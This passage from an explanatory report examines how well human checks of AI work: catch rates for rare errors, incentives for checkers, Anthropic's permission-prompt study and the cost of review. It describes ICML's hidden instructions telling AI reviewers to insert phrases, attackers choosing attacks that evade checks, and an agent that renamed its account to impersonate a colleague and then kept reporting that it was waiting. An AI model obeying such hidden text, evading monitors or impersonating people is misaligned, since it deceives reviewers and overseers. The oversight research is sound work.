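The formula treats *d* as a fixed number, but it depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. Suppose the penalty is four times the gain and checks catch 60% of attacks on average, so the clinic checks a third of its answers. If checks catch only 30% of one kind of attack, attackers will use that kind and gain half of *G* per attempt on average. The clinic therefore needs the catch rate for the attacks its doctors are worst at spotting, which may be very low if the AI's own explanation can sway the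 doctor doing the check. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch an AI's rare errors.

The penalty matters only if the clinic can identify the attacker. An anonymous attacker abroad may lose nothing when a check exposes an attempt, and when *F* is zero the formula requires a perfect check of every answer. They can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 50% chance of exposure, five attempts give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds.

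The checks must also be unpredictable to the attacker. If the clinic reviews only the AI's low-confidence answers, an attacker who can make the AI give a confident wrong answer faces no check. Choosing cases at random prevents this, but the checks become predictable again if a busy doctor skips some of the chosen cases.

Checking can also introduce errors. The doctor in an earlier example caught six of the AI's ten errors per 1,000 scans but rejected 20 right answers. If she checked a random 83% of scans, she would stop five ordinary errors and add about 17, leaving 22 errors instead of 10. Her checks would be worthwhile only if the attacks they deterred would have done more harm than the 12 extra errors. The clinic could reduce the added errors by sending the scans she disputes to a second doctor.

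Finally, deterring attacks weakens the reason for checking. Suppose each check costs 1 and a successful attack costs the clinic 100. If checks catch 60% of attacks, they are worth their cost only when at least 1.7% of answers are attacks. A clinic that decided week by week how much to check would cut back when attacks became rarer than that, and the attacks would return. To keep deterring them, the clinic has to commit to a rate of checking even when attacks are so rare that the checks seem wasteful.

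### A conference tests its reviewers

ICML has since used hidden text itself to find out which reviewers were relying on AI. For its 2026 meeting, it assigned some reviewers, none of whom had strongly preferred to use AI, to a policy that banned it. It then hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any AI to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban contained the phrases. Staff checked each case by hand. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The other 108 had no linked paper because they were not reviewing in return for a submission of their own.

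In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Since the conference checked every paper, *p* was 1, and for a reviewer who pasted in an AI's review unchanged, *d* was about 0.8. By the formula, copying would be worthwhile only for someone who valued the time saved at more than four times the loss of a paper. Few of the 398 can have valued it that highly. The check probably failed to deter them because they hadn't heard of it or didn't think about it, although it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

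Publicity also makes this check easier to evade. Agarwal and colleagues say it was not difficult to get round and may have caught only the most careless copying. The catch rate can't be calculated from the 795 cases because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without leaving the phrases. Organisers need people to know that a check exists but not how it works. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid instructions in its 2026 submissions and refused to discuss them in detail for this reason, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

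The secrecy caused trouble for honest reviewers and authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed the hidden text in the first NeurIPS paper he reviewed, assumed its authors were cheating and rejected it. He withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. He thinks such traps damage the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML check, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from AI.

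## How often do human checkers catch rare errors?

A doctor checking an AI with a 1% error rate is looking for something that turns up once in 100 scans. People often miss things that rare, including things they would easily find if they came up more often. The share of errors a doctor catches therefore tends to fall as the AI improves and its errors become rarer, so a clinic can't assume that a catch rate measured in one setting will hold in another.

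### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of cases that contain what people are looking for. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did, according to Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. The table shows what would happen if a doctor missed an AI's errors at the same rates.

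| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 scans | Share the doctor misses | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The better AI still leaves fewer errors. However, a clinic that measured the doctor's miss rate when half the answers were wrong would expect 0.7 errors to remain at a 1% error rate, but three would remain. Many experiments on checking AI use high error rates because they would otherwise need thousands of cases. In the study by Shi and colleagues, for example, the models were wrong on about a third of the items.

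Kunar describes several explanations for the effect. People searching for a rare target give up sooner, and eye-tracking shows they look at less of the image. They also demand more evidence before they say a target is there. Some misses are slips by people used to pressing the "absent" key, but many remain when people can correct their answers.

Demanding more evidence when cancer is rare can be sensible. Suppose a suspicious patch is four times as likely to appear on a scan with cancer as on a healthy one. If half of all scans show cancer, a patient with the patch probably has it. If one in 100 does, the odds that a patient with the patch has cancer are 4 to 99, a chance of about 4%, and a doctor who wants to make as few errors as possible should call the scan clear. But like the simple argument for deferring to AI, this reasoning fails when some errors are worse than others. If missing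 a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should flag the patch.

### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large teaching hospital, with each case going to one radiologist. This raised the share of screened women with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

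The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test. Of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the test, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the test, a difference that could be due to chance.

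Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tasks, distinguishes the criterion, which is how much evidence someone demands before reporting a target, from sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from everything else. If only the criterion had changed, the rise in misses should have come with a fall in false alarms to about 10%. False alarms fell only to 20%, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic. This is uncertain with only 100 cases.

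The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the session was a test and that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues think this should have made them less careful, so it would not explain why they found more cancers in the test. It is hard to arrange a comparison that varies only prevalence, because radiologists would notice if half their real patients had cancer, and a test with 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy scans.

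### When feedback makes it worse

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches where 40% to 60% of trials had a target and searches where 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity barely changed, and the small difference could be due to chance. The shift was not reliably smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices.

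The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom find out quickly whether they were right. But radiologists seldom find out quickly either, and those in the hospital study still missed many more cancers in the clinic.

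People who approve an AI's actions probably get this kind of feedback without anyone planning it, because the actions they approve almost never cause problems.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that researchers left less striking results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues found roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could get usable data for fewer than half. Most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5% and few went below 1%, so they provide little evidence about how well people would check an AI that errs once in 10,000 answers.

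### Planting known cases

If people miss errors because errors are rare, a clinic could plant some to make them more common. Wolfe and colleagues tried this with simulated baggage. Volunteers judged 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target. They also judged occasional blocks of 40 images, half with a target, and got feedback on these. They then missed no more targets in the 2% trials than in the 50% ones, although they raised more false alarms.

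Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted cases through the task instead. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 real trials contained a T. Students found a larger share of these real Ts when the task also included 50 trials that always had a T and showed them where it was. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In two later versions with a second target, an O hidden among Qs, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76% in one and from 69% to 74% in the other.

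When all the planted cases contained one letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other target letter. When a letter appeared in 20% of the planted cases, they found slightly more of it, and the gain grew as the share rose. Eye-tracking suggested this was because students who mostly saw planted Os looked first at the round letters, so they found Os sooner but did not examine more of the display.

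Someone checking an AI's answers may react in the same way. A clinic can plant the kinds of error it has seen before, and its doctors may get better at finding those. But this will probably not help them notice when the AI misses a type of tumour that no planted case contained.

Planting cases can also do more harm than good. In Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked whether the second reader's time would be better used on planted cases. In their alternative, one person read each image, and the researchers added enough planted targets to raise the prevalence from 4% to 44%. The readers were mostly students, who knew about the planted cases and got feedback on them. Each reader had the same workload under both systems.

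In the first experiment, the target was a T on a noisy background. Readers who were shown planted cases probably found more Ts, but they may also have raised more false alarms. In the second, the target was a fuzzy disc that looked more like a tumour. Readers again found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and readers got no better at telling targets from background. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one.

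The two studies' results probably differ because a T among Ls is obvious once someone looks straight at it, while a faint disc isn't. Searching more thoroughly for Ts therefore adds few false reports, but someone who expects more discs will report more things that aren't discs. On this reasoning, planted cases should help someone watching for an AI's blatant errors more than someone judging borderline scans. In the earlier example, the doctor caught six of the AI's ten errors and rejected 20 right answers, which left 24 errors per 1,000 scans. If planted cases led her to catch eight errors but reject 60 right answers, the clinic would have 62 errors per 1,000 scans.

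Other remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list attempts to make people wait before answering, to show them half of the image at a time, and to mark the parts they had not yet looked at. None of these removed the effect. Asking people which item looked *most* like the target, instead of whether there was a target, did remove it. But this produces a suspect on every trial, and the effect came back when researchers also asked whether the suspect was really a target.

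Airports already plant test cases on a large scale through a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. Its main purposes are to train screeners and measure their performance. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted it detected more threats than airports that had not, but performance data on the system are classified.

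### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran the largest test of human checks on an AI's actions before changing how its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission. By default, Claude Code used to prompt the user to approve or reject a command before running it. Anthropic compared people's answers with those of a classifier, an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous.

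A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

| | Blocked by the classifier | Allowed by the classifier | Total |
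|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejected by the tester** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Approved by the tester** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier also tended to get past the testers.

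Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Still, we would expect this drop if people gradually stopped reading commands after approving many harmless ones.

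Records of real use suggest the same habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though this is weak evidence on its own, since most commands are safe and a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a piece of work. This shows that the same people are willing to say no when they are deciding what the work should be, but it is not a catch rate, because users may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

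Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users catch no errors through prompts in these sessions, however often people who read the prompts catch them.

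There are several reasons to be cautious about the 13.6%. Anthropic sells the product, chose the commands, judged which were clearly dangerous, and used the results to justify making the classifier the default in August 2026. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. People guarding their own projects may be more careful, although they may also be more absorbed in the work.

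More basically, Anthropic's account gives no rate of false overrides for either side of the experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% alone does not show that the classifier can tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic does say that Claude usually finds a safer route after a block, which makes a mistaken block less harmful.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These sessions were real work, but a model graded them, and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

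### Second readers of mammograms

Catch rates are much higher among specialists whose whole task is to check. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was a commercial AI for a random half of the cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, delete them or add new ones.

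How often they removed the AI's false alarms depended on what the AI had marked.

| What the AI had wrongly marked | Times a second reader saw it | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications (coarse specks of calcium) | 46 | 63% |
| Microcalcifications (fine specks of calcium) | 177 | 46% |
| Masses | 42 | 21% |

A single catch rate for the AI's false alarms would have hidden a threefold difference between macrocalcifications and masses. With AI and human first readers combined, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed (38%).

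The radiologists were not too trusting of the AI. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first as when a person did. Telling the second reader who had made the first reading also raised the rate at which they corrected errors, from 13.6% to 19.1%. But their scepticism led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, while they dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. It also didn't make up for the AI's extra false alarms, and final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did.

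Sossavi and colleagues warn that their correction rates are not estimates for ordinary screening, because the many cancers in their sample may have made the readers more vigilant. In ordinary screening, where about 0.6% of women have cancer, they calculate that only 2.7% of the women recalled after an AI-first reading would have it. A second reader who is used to deleting marks might then delete more correct ones. That would fit the Swedish trial in which radiologists dismissed over 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged. In Sossavi's study, the second readers had also been trained on the AI's common mistakes, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

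### Looking before seeing the AI's answer

The second readers in that study saw the first reader's marks from the start. Shi and colleagues had suggested asking people for their own answer before showing them advice, and Kunar tested a version of this for rare targets. Untrained volunteers used simulated computer cues to look for cancers that appeared in 10% of mammograms. In the first experiment, the cue marked the right place for 60% of the cancers and the wrong place for 20%, and gave no warning of the other 20%.

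Earlier experiments had shown that such cues help people find the cancers that the cues mark correctly but make them miss many more of the others. In Kunar's second experiment, people who searched each image themselves and were then always shown the cues missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the cues from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Letting people choose whether to see the cues worked less well, because they called them up on only 34% of trials.

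Each experiment had only 20 participants, none of whom was a radiologist. Showing the cues after a first look may also make that look less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of an image on their first look if they knew that computer cues would follow, as if relying on the cues to catch what they missed.

### Why better AI makes checking harder to pay for

A careless checker might also be responding sensibly to how an employer pays. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more an employer must pay people to check it properly. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox".

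A simple version takes four steps.

1. The AI errs on a share *p* of scans. A doctor who checks a scan carefully catches a share *q* of those errors, and the effort costs her *c*. If she just accepts the AI's answer, she catches none.
2. The clinic can't see her effort, so it pays a bonus *B* whenever the final answer is right.
3. Without effort, she earns the bonus with probability 1 − *p*. With effort, she earns it with probability 1 − *p* + *pq*.
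4. Effort therefore raises her expected pay by *Bpq*, and it is worth her while only if *B* ≥ *c*/(*pq*).

If careful checking costs the doctor 1 and catches half of the AI's errors, the bonus for a correct final answer has to be 200 when the AI errs on 1% of scans, and 2,000 when it errs on 0.1%. The clinic pays this bonus on almost every scan, since almost every final answer is right. At a 1% error rate, it would spend an average of about 199 per scan to get effort that costs the doctor 1.

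This result assumes that the clinic can reward the doctor but not fine her. If it could fine her 200 for each wrong final answer, she would have the same reason to check, and a fee of about 2 per scan would cover her effort and her expected fines. But few people would take a job in which missing one tumour by honest mistake could cost them the pay for 100 scans.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. This holds for any non-negative payment that depends only on whether the final answers are right, including simple bonuses, random spot checks of finished work and payments for agreeing with other checkers. For the most general schemes, the proven minimum rises much more slowly than for simple bonuses. If the worker cares only about average pay, it rises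 in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, that minimum rises by half instead of tenfold.

Both teams' results are theorems about people who weigh effort against money, not measurements of how real doctors behave. Professional pride or fear of harming a patient would lower the bonus needed, although Knowledge at Wharton, in a partly AI-generated summary of the research, advises managers not to rely on professional norms alone. Better pay would not solve the whole problem, because the radiologists in the hospital study had every reason to care about their patients and still missed 30% of the cancers.

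### Proposed remedies

According to the Wharton summary, managers might rationally respond to the paradox by delaying adoption of the better AI, using it without a human check and accepting the occasional failure, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests making oversight cheaper, for example by paying for it explicitly and having people decide when to trust the AI instead of checking everything.

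It also recommends an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. Suppose the AI still errs on 1% of scans, but all the errors fall within a recognisable 5% of them. Its error rate on those scans is 20%, so by the formula the bonus needed there is only 10, and nobody has to check the rest. This works only if the doctor can recognise the risky scans, which people often cannot do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines a related difficulty, that workers may misjudge how capable the AI is and so put in the wrong amount of effort.

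Yin and colleagues propose paying checkers to catch planted errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share ρ of tasks, without telling the checker which, and pays a bonus *b* for each one the checker corrects. Effort is then worthwhile for the checker if *b* ≥ *c*/(ρ*q*), which no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If the clinic plants errors in 5% of scans, the bonus has to be 40. The doctor catches half of the planted errors, so the clinic pays an average of 1 per scan.

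| AI's error rate | Average bonus paid per scan, for right answers | Average bonus paid per scan, for planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 199 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 | 1 |

The clinic would also have to prepare the planted errors, pay for the time spent on them, and make sure none reached a patient.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on two real datasets, one from an opinion survey and one about proteins, using a limited number of human-checked answers to estimate a figure. It cost 70% to 80% less than other methods for the same precision. However, the workers were simulated. They responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, and the researchers chose the rate at which effort led to catches.

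The model also assumes that a worker who finds no error submits the AI's answer. With yes-or-no questions, a real worker could reject every answer and collect every bonus without looking at any scans. The clinic would also have to penalize wrong rejections, and set the penalty carefully, because a doctor who fears it may let real errors through.

Checkers must also be unable to recognise planted errors without doing the work. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing its real past mistakes. Real mistakes look more natural but are scarce when the AI seldom errs. They also include only the kinds of error that somebody noticed, so planting them may not help checkers catch new kinds, as with the letter that Becker's students never saw in a planted case.

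## Does human checking keep its value once the AI is better than its overseers?

A clinic has to know whether careful checks are worth having before it decides how to pay its doctors for them. A better AI leaves fewer errors for a check to stop, but the check takes about as much of the doctor's time as before, and her wrong rejections do about as much harm.

### The net value of a check

Suppose the AI errs on a share *p* of cases. A checker catches a share *d* of these errors, and each catch avoids a loss of *L*. The checker also rejects a share *f* of the right answers, at a loss of *M* each, and every check costs *c*. On average, checking one case is then worth

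*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* − *c*.

Suppose an AI errs on 0.1% of cases and a human checker catches 13.6% of its errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands. The checker also wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, at a loss of 10 each, and every check adds a loss of 0.5. If an AI error causes a loss of 10,000, catching errors saves an average of 1.36 per case, wrong rejections lose 0.10, and checking gives a net gain of 0.76. If an AI error causes a loss of 1,000, catching errors saves 0.14 per case and checking gives a net loss of 0.46. Checking breaks even when an AI error causes a loss of about 4,400. The table gives this break-even loss for other error rates and for a much better checker.

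| AI's error rate | Checker catches 13.6% of errors | Checker catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 440 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 4,400 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 44,000 | 10,000 |

Each time the AI's error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level, the break-even cost rises tenfold. Checking therefore keeps its value only if the catch rate or the cost of an error rises as fast as the error rate falls, unless checks become much cheaper and false overrides much rarer. The catch rate cannot keep pace for long, because it can rise at most about sevenfold from 13.6%, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors get rarer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people lose the skills that checking requires when an automated system does most of the work. They trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of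 automation in 1983.

Errors could well become more harmful, because people give better AIs more dangerous work. Severe errors may also decline more slowly than ordinary ones. Researchers at Princeton report that the reliability of reasoning models has not improved as quickly as their accuracy. The latest leading models broke rules much less often overall, but they still occasionally committed severe violations, and wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

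In the formula, *L* should be the average cost of the errors the checker catches, which can differ from the average cost of all errors. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost 1,000 each and the last costs 901,000, so the average is 10,000. If the checker catches 13.6% of the ordinary errors and never catches the costly kind, checking loses about 0.47 per case, although using the average cost of all errors would give a gain of 0.76.

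### What people add on average

People and AIs can also divide the work, with each deciding some of the cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises older evidence from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors, in which teams of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. Gains were more likely when people were better than the AI to begin with, or when the AI did only part of the task. On that evidence, gains should become less likely as AI improves.

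Jain and his team at Google DeepMind tested a case where the AI was already better than its overseers. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was factually accurate, and 1,918 sentences had reference answers from careful human raters. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict was its answer, and the share of attempts that gave that verdict was its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

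The team then let people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority of the raters was right on 71.3%. This raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. When raters could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Human checking had cut the error rate from 12.3% to 8.7%, even though the AI was the better judge overall.

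The first of these gains took a lot of human work. People made about 1,500 judgements on the 280 sentences, roughly 5.5 per sentence, to correct about 30 more sentences than they spoiled. At the raters' average speed, that is about two hours of work for each additional correct sentence, which could be worthwhile for a medical claim but not for a film review. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best, so it might do slightly worse on new sentences, although many other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

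Rishub Jain later led a broader test with weaker results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, used questions on science, long documents, factual searches and detecting deception. On the 952 questions in the final comparison, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of three or more people was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of dividing the questions between the model and people by confidence scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the model alone.

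People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfectly dividing the questions between them would have scored about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people would get right and it would get wrong, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance. A study of this size also had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points. The participants were not experts, and the hardest questions were at doctoral level. Specialists might have added more, at a higher cost.

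People came closest to the AI in detecting deception. On one set of conversations, they were right 83.3% of the time and the AI was right 81.7% of the time. People noticed social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI noticed technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. This is some reason to keep people checking such cases, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to identify the cases they would get right.

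### Same accuracy, different amounts of review

How much review an AI needs therefore depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI systems on 750 medical audits. In each audit, the AI read a patient's record and answered a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI, used half of the cases to choose a confidence cutoff for each system and the other half to test it. Cases below the cutoff went to a human reviewer, so that

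overall reliability = (share accepted × AI's accuracy on those) + (share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy).

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better than GPT-5.4's did. By the formula above, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases that nobody reviewed, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%.

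The exact size of the ten-point gap is uncertain. Both systems exceeded the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. This was partly because the researchers built in a safety margin and partly because a cutoff can only fall between the confidence scores a system gives. Two other systems with equal accuracy, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, needed review rates of 61.9% and 33.9%, although Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems over a range of targets.

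A larger doubt is how accurate the reviewers would be. Nobody reviewed the cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which describes another method for choosing cutoffs, assumes that reviewers never err. But the cases an AI is unsure about are often hard for people too. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people working without help were right on only 28.4% of the questions where the AI was least confident. Clinicians reading medical records should do far better than that, but how much better would have to be measured.

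Chatrath and colleagues partly answer this doubt by calculating the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would qualify. Sonnet 5 would qualify if reviewers were right on at least 67.7% of the cases sent to them, while the threshold for GPT-5.4 is 80.5%. A hospital can compare these thresholds with its own doctors' record.

The same equation shows when this kind of review stops working. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the AI is right on 95% of even its least confident cases, sending any case to a reviewer lowers overall reliability. Reviewers' general ability then matters less than whether they have something the AI lacks.

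### Information the AI does not have

The forecaster who knows that the professor has broken his leg has an advantage over any formula that wasn't given that fact, however good the formula becomes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies how long this advantage lasts. In its model, the benefit of giving a person an AI's advice is the value of the information the advice adds, minus a penalty for using the advice badly.

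They concentrate on one way of using it badly, counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and then gets a blood test result that is four times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't. The chance is now about 31%. An AI that has seen the same test also reports that the evidence favours the disease by four to one. A doctor who treats this report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 64%. She may then order an operation that the evidence does not justify, although neither she nor the AI misread the test.

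What happens as the AI improves depends on how much its information overlaps with the person's:

- With little overlap, a person advised by the AI at first does better than either alone. Eventually the AI alone does better.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse. A stronger one makes the team better than either alone, and a stronger one still does best by itself.
- With a large overlap, the advised person is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over.

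In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best. The person still has useful information that the AI lacks, but its value falls below the damage from double counting. Amin and colleagues stress that this assumes people never get better at using AI. Clinics could also avoid the damage by having doctors enter what they know into the AI's record, as Lange suggested, and leaving the final weighing to the AI. The theory includes only one kind of human mistake, so it can't be used to predict when the AI alone will do best in a clinic.

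### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Few people could quickly find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm with a pencil that 83 × 97 does. When an answer comes with evidence this easy to check, a checker can have a high catch rate and almost no false overrides, however much better the AI is at finding answers.

Most real evidence is less conclusive than a multiplication, but it can still help. In the fact-checking study, seeing quotations from sources raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, so the quotations did no detectable harm. Versions that also showed the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters less accurate when the verdict was wrong.

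In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more skilled, with 82.7% accuracy on their own, and the quotations no longer improved their judgements of the hard sentences. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Giving the hard cases to people without any help still raised overall accuracy to 90.3%. A company that tested its checking arrangements only once would have missed these changes.

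Arithmetic is also easy for a computer to check. The more conclusive the evidence, the less need there is for a person to check it. People add most where the evidence can settle a question for someone who understands it but is too varied for a fixed program to verify, such as whether a quotation supports a claim. A scan offers little evidence of this sort. The AI can mark a spot, but a doctor who cannot see the tumour there cannot verify the finding without a biopsy.

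A person who supervised the Go program KataGo and changed its ordinary moves would nearly always make them worse. But someone who knew about its weakness with ring-shaped groups could step in when one formed and save a game. Finding that weakness took a deliberate search for flaws.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The case for a human check is strongest where an error is rare and permanent, because *L* can then be very large. Mitchell and colleagues give examples of such errors by AI agents, including deleting files, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data. They argue that reviewing the finished work is too late to prevent these errors, and that testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. So someone has to be able to intervene while the agent is working.

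Very few of an agent's actions change anything outside its own work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only the renaming and the message affected anything outside its own work. A person who had to approve only changes to shared systems and messages to other people would have read two requests, compared with 98 if they had to approve every action.

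Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have undone either change. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that such a restoration would have been enough in 35. When a company can cheaply reverse an error, *L* is small, so by the formula a person's approval is rarely worth its cost.

### Checking everything, checking by stakes and automated checking

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and errs on 0.1% of them. An error costs 10,000 on 500 of the actions and 100 on the other 9,500. The human checker is the same as in the first example. The hypothetical automated check catches 60% of errors, wrongly rejects 1% of correct actions, and costs 0.01 per check.

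| Arrangement | Value on 500 high-stakes actions | Value on the other 9,500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks everything | +380 | −5,570 | −5,190 |
| A person checks high-stakes actions only | +380 | 0 | +380 |
| Software checks everything | +2,945 | −474 | +2,471 |
| Software checks high-stakes actions only | +2,945 | 0 | +2,945 |

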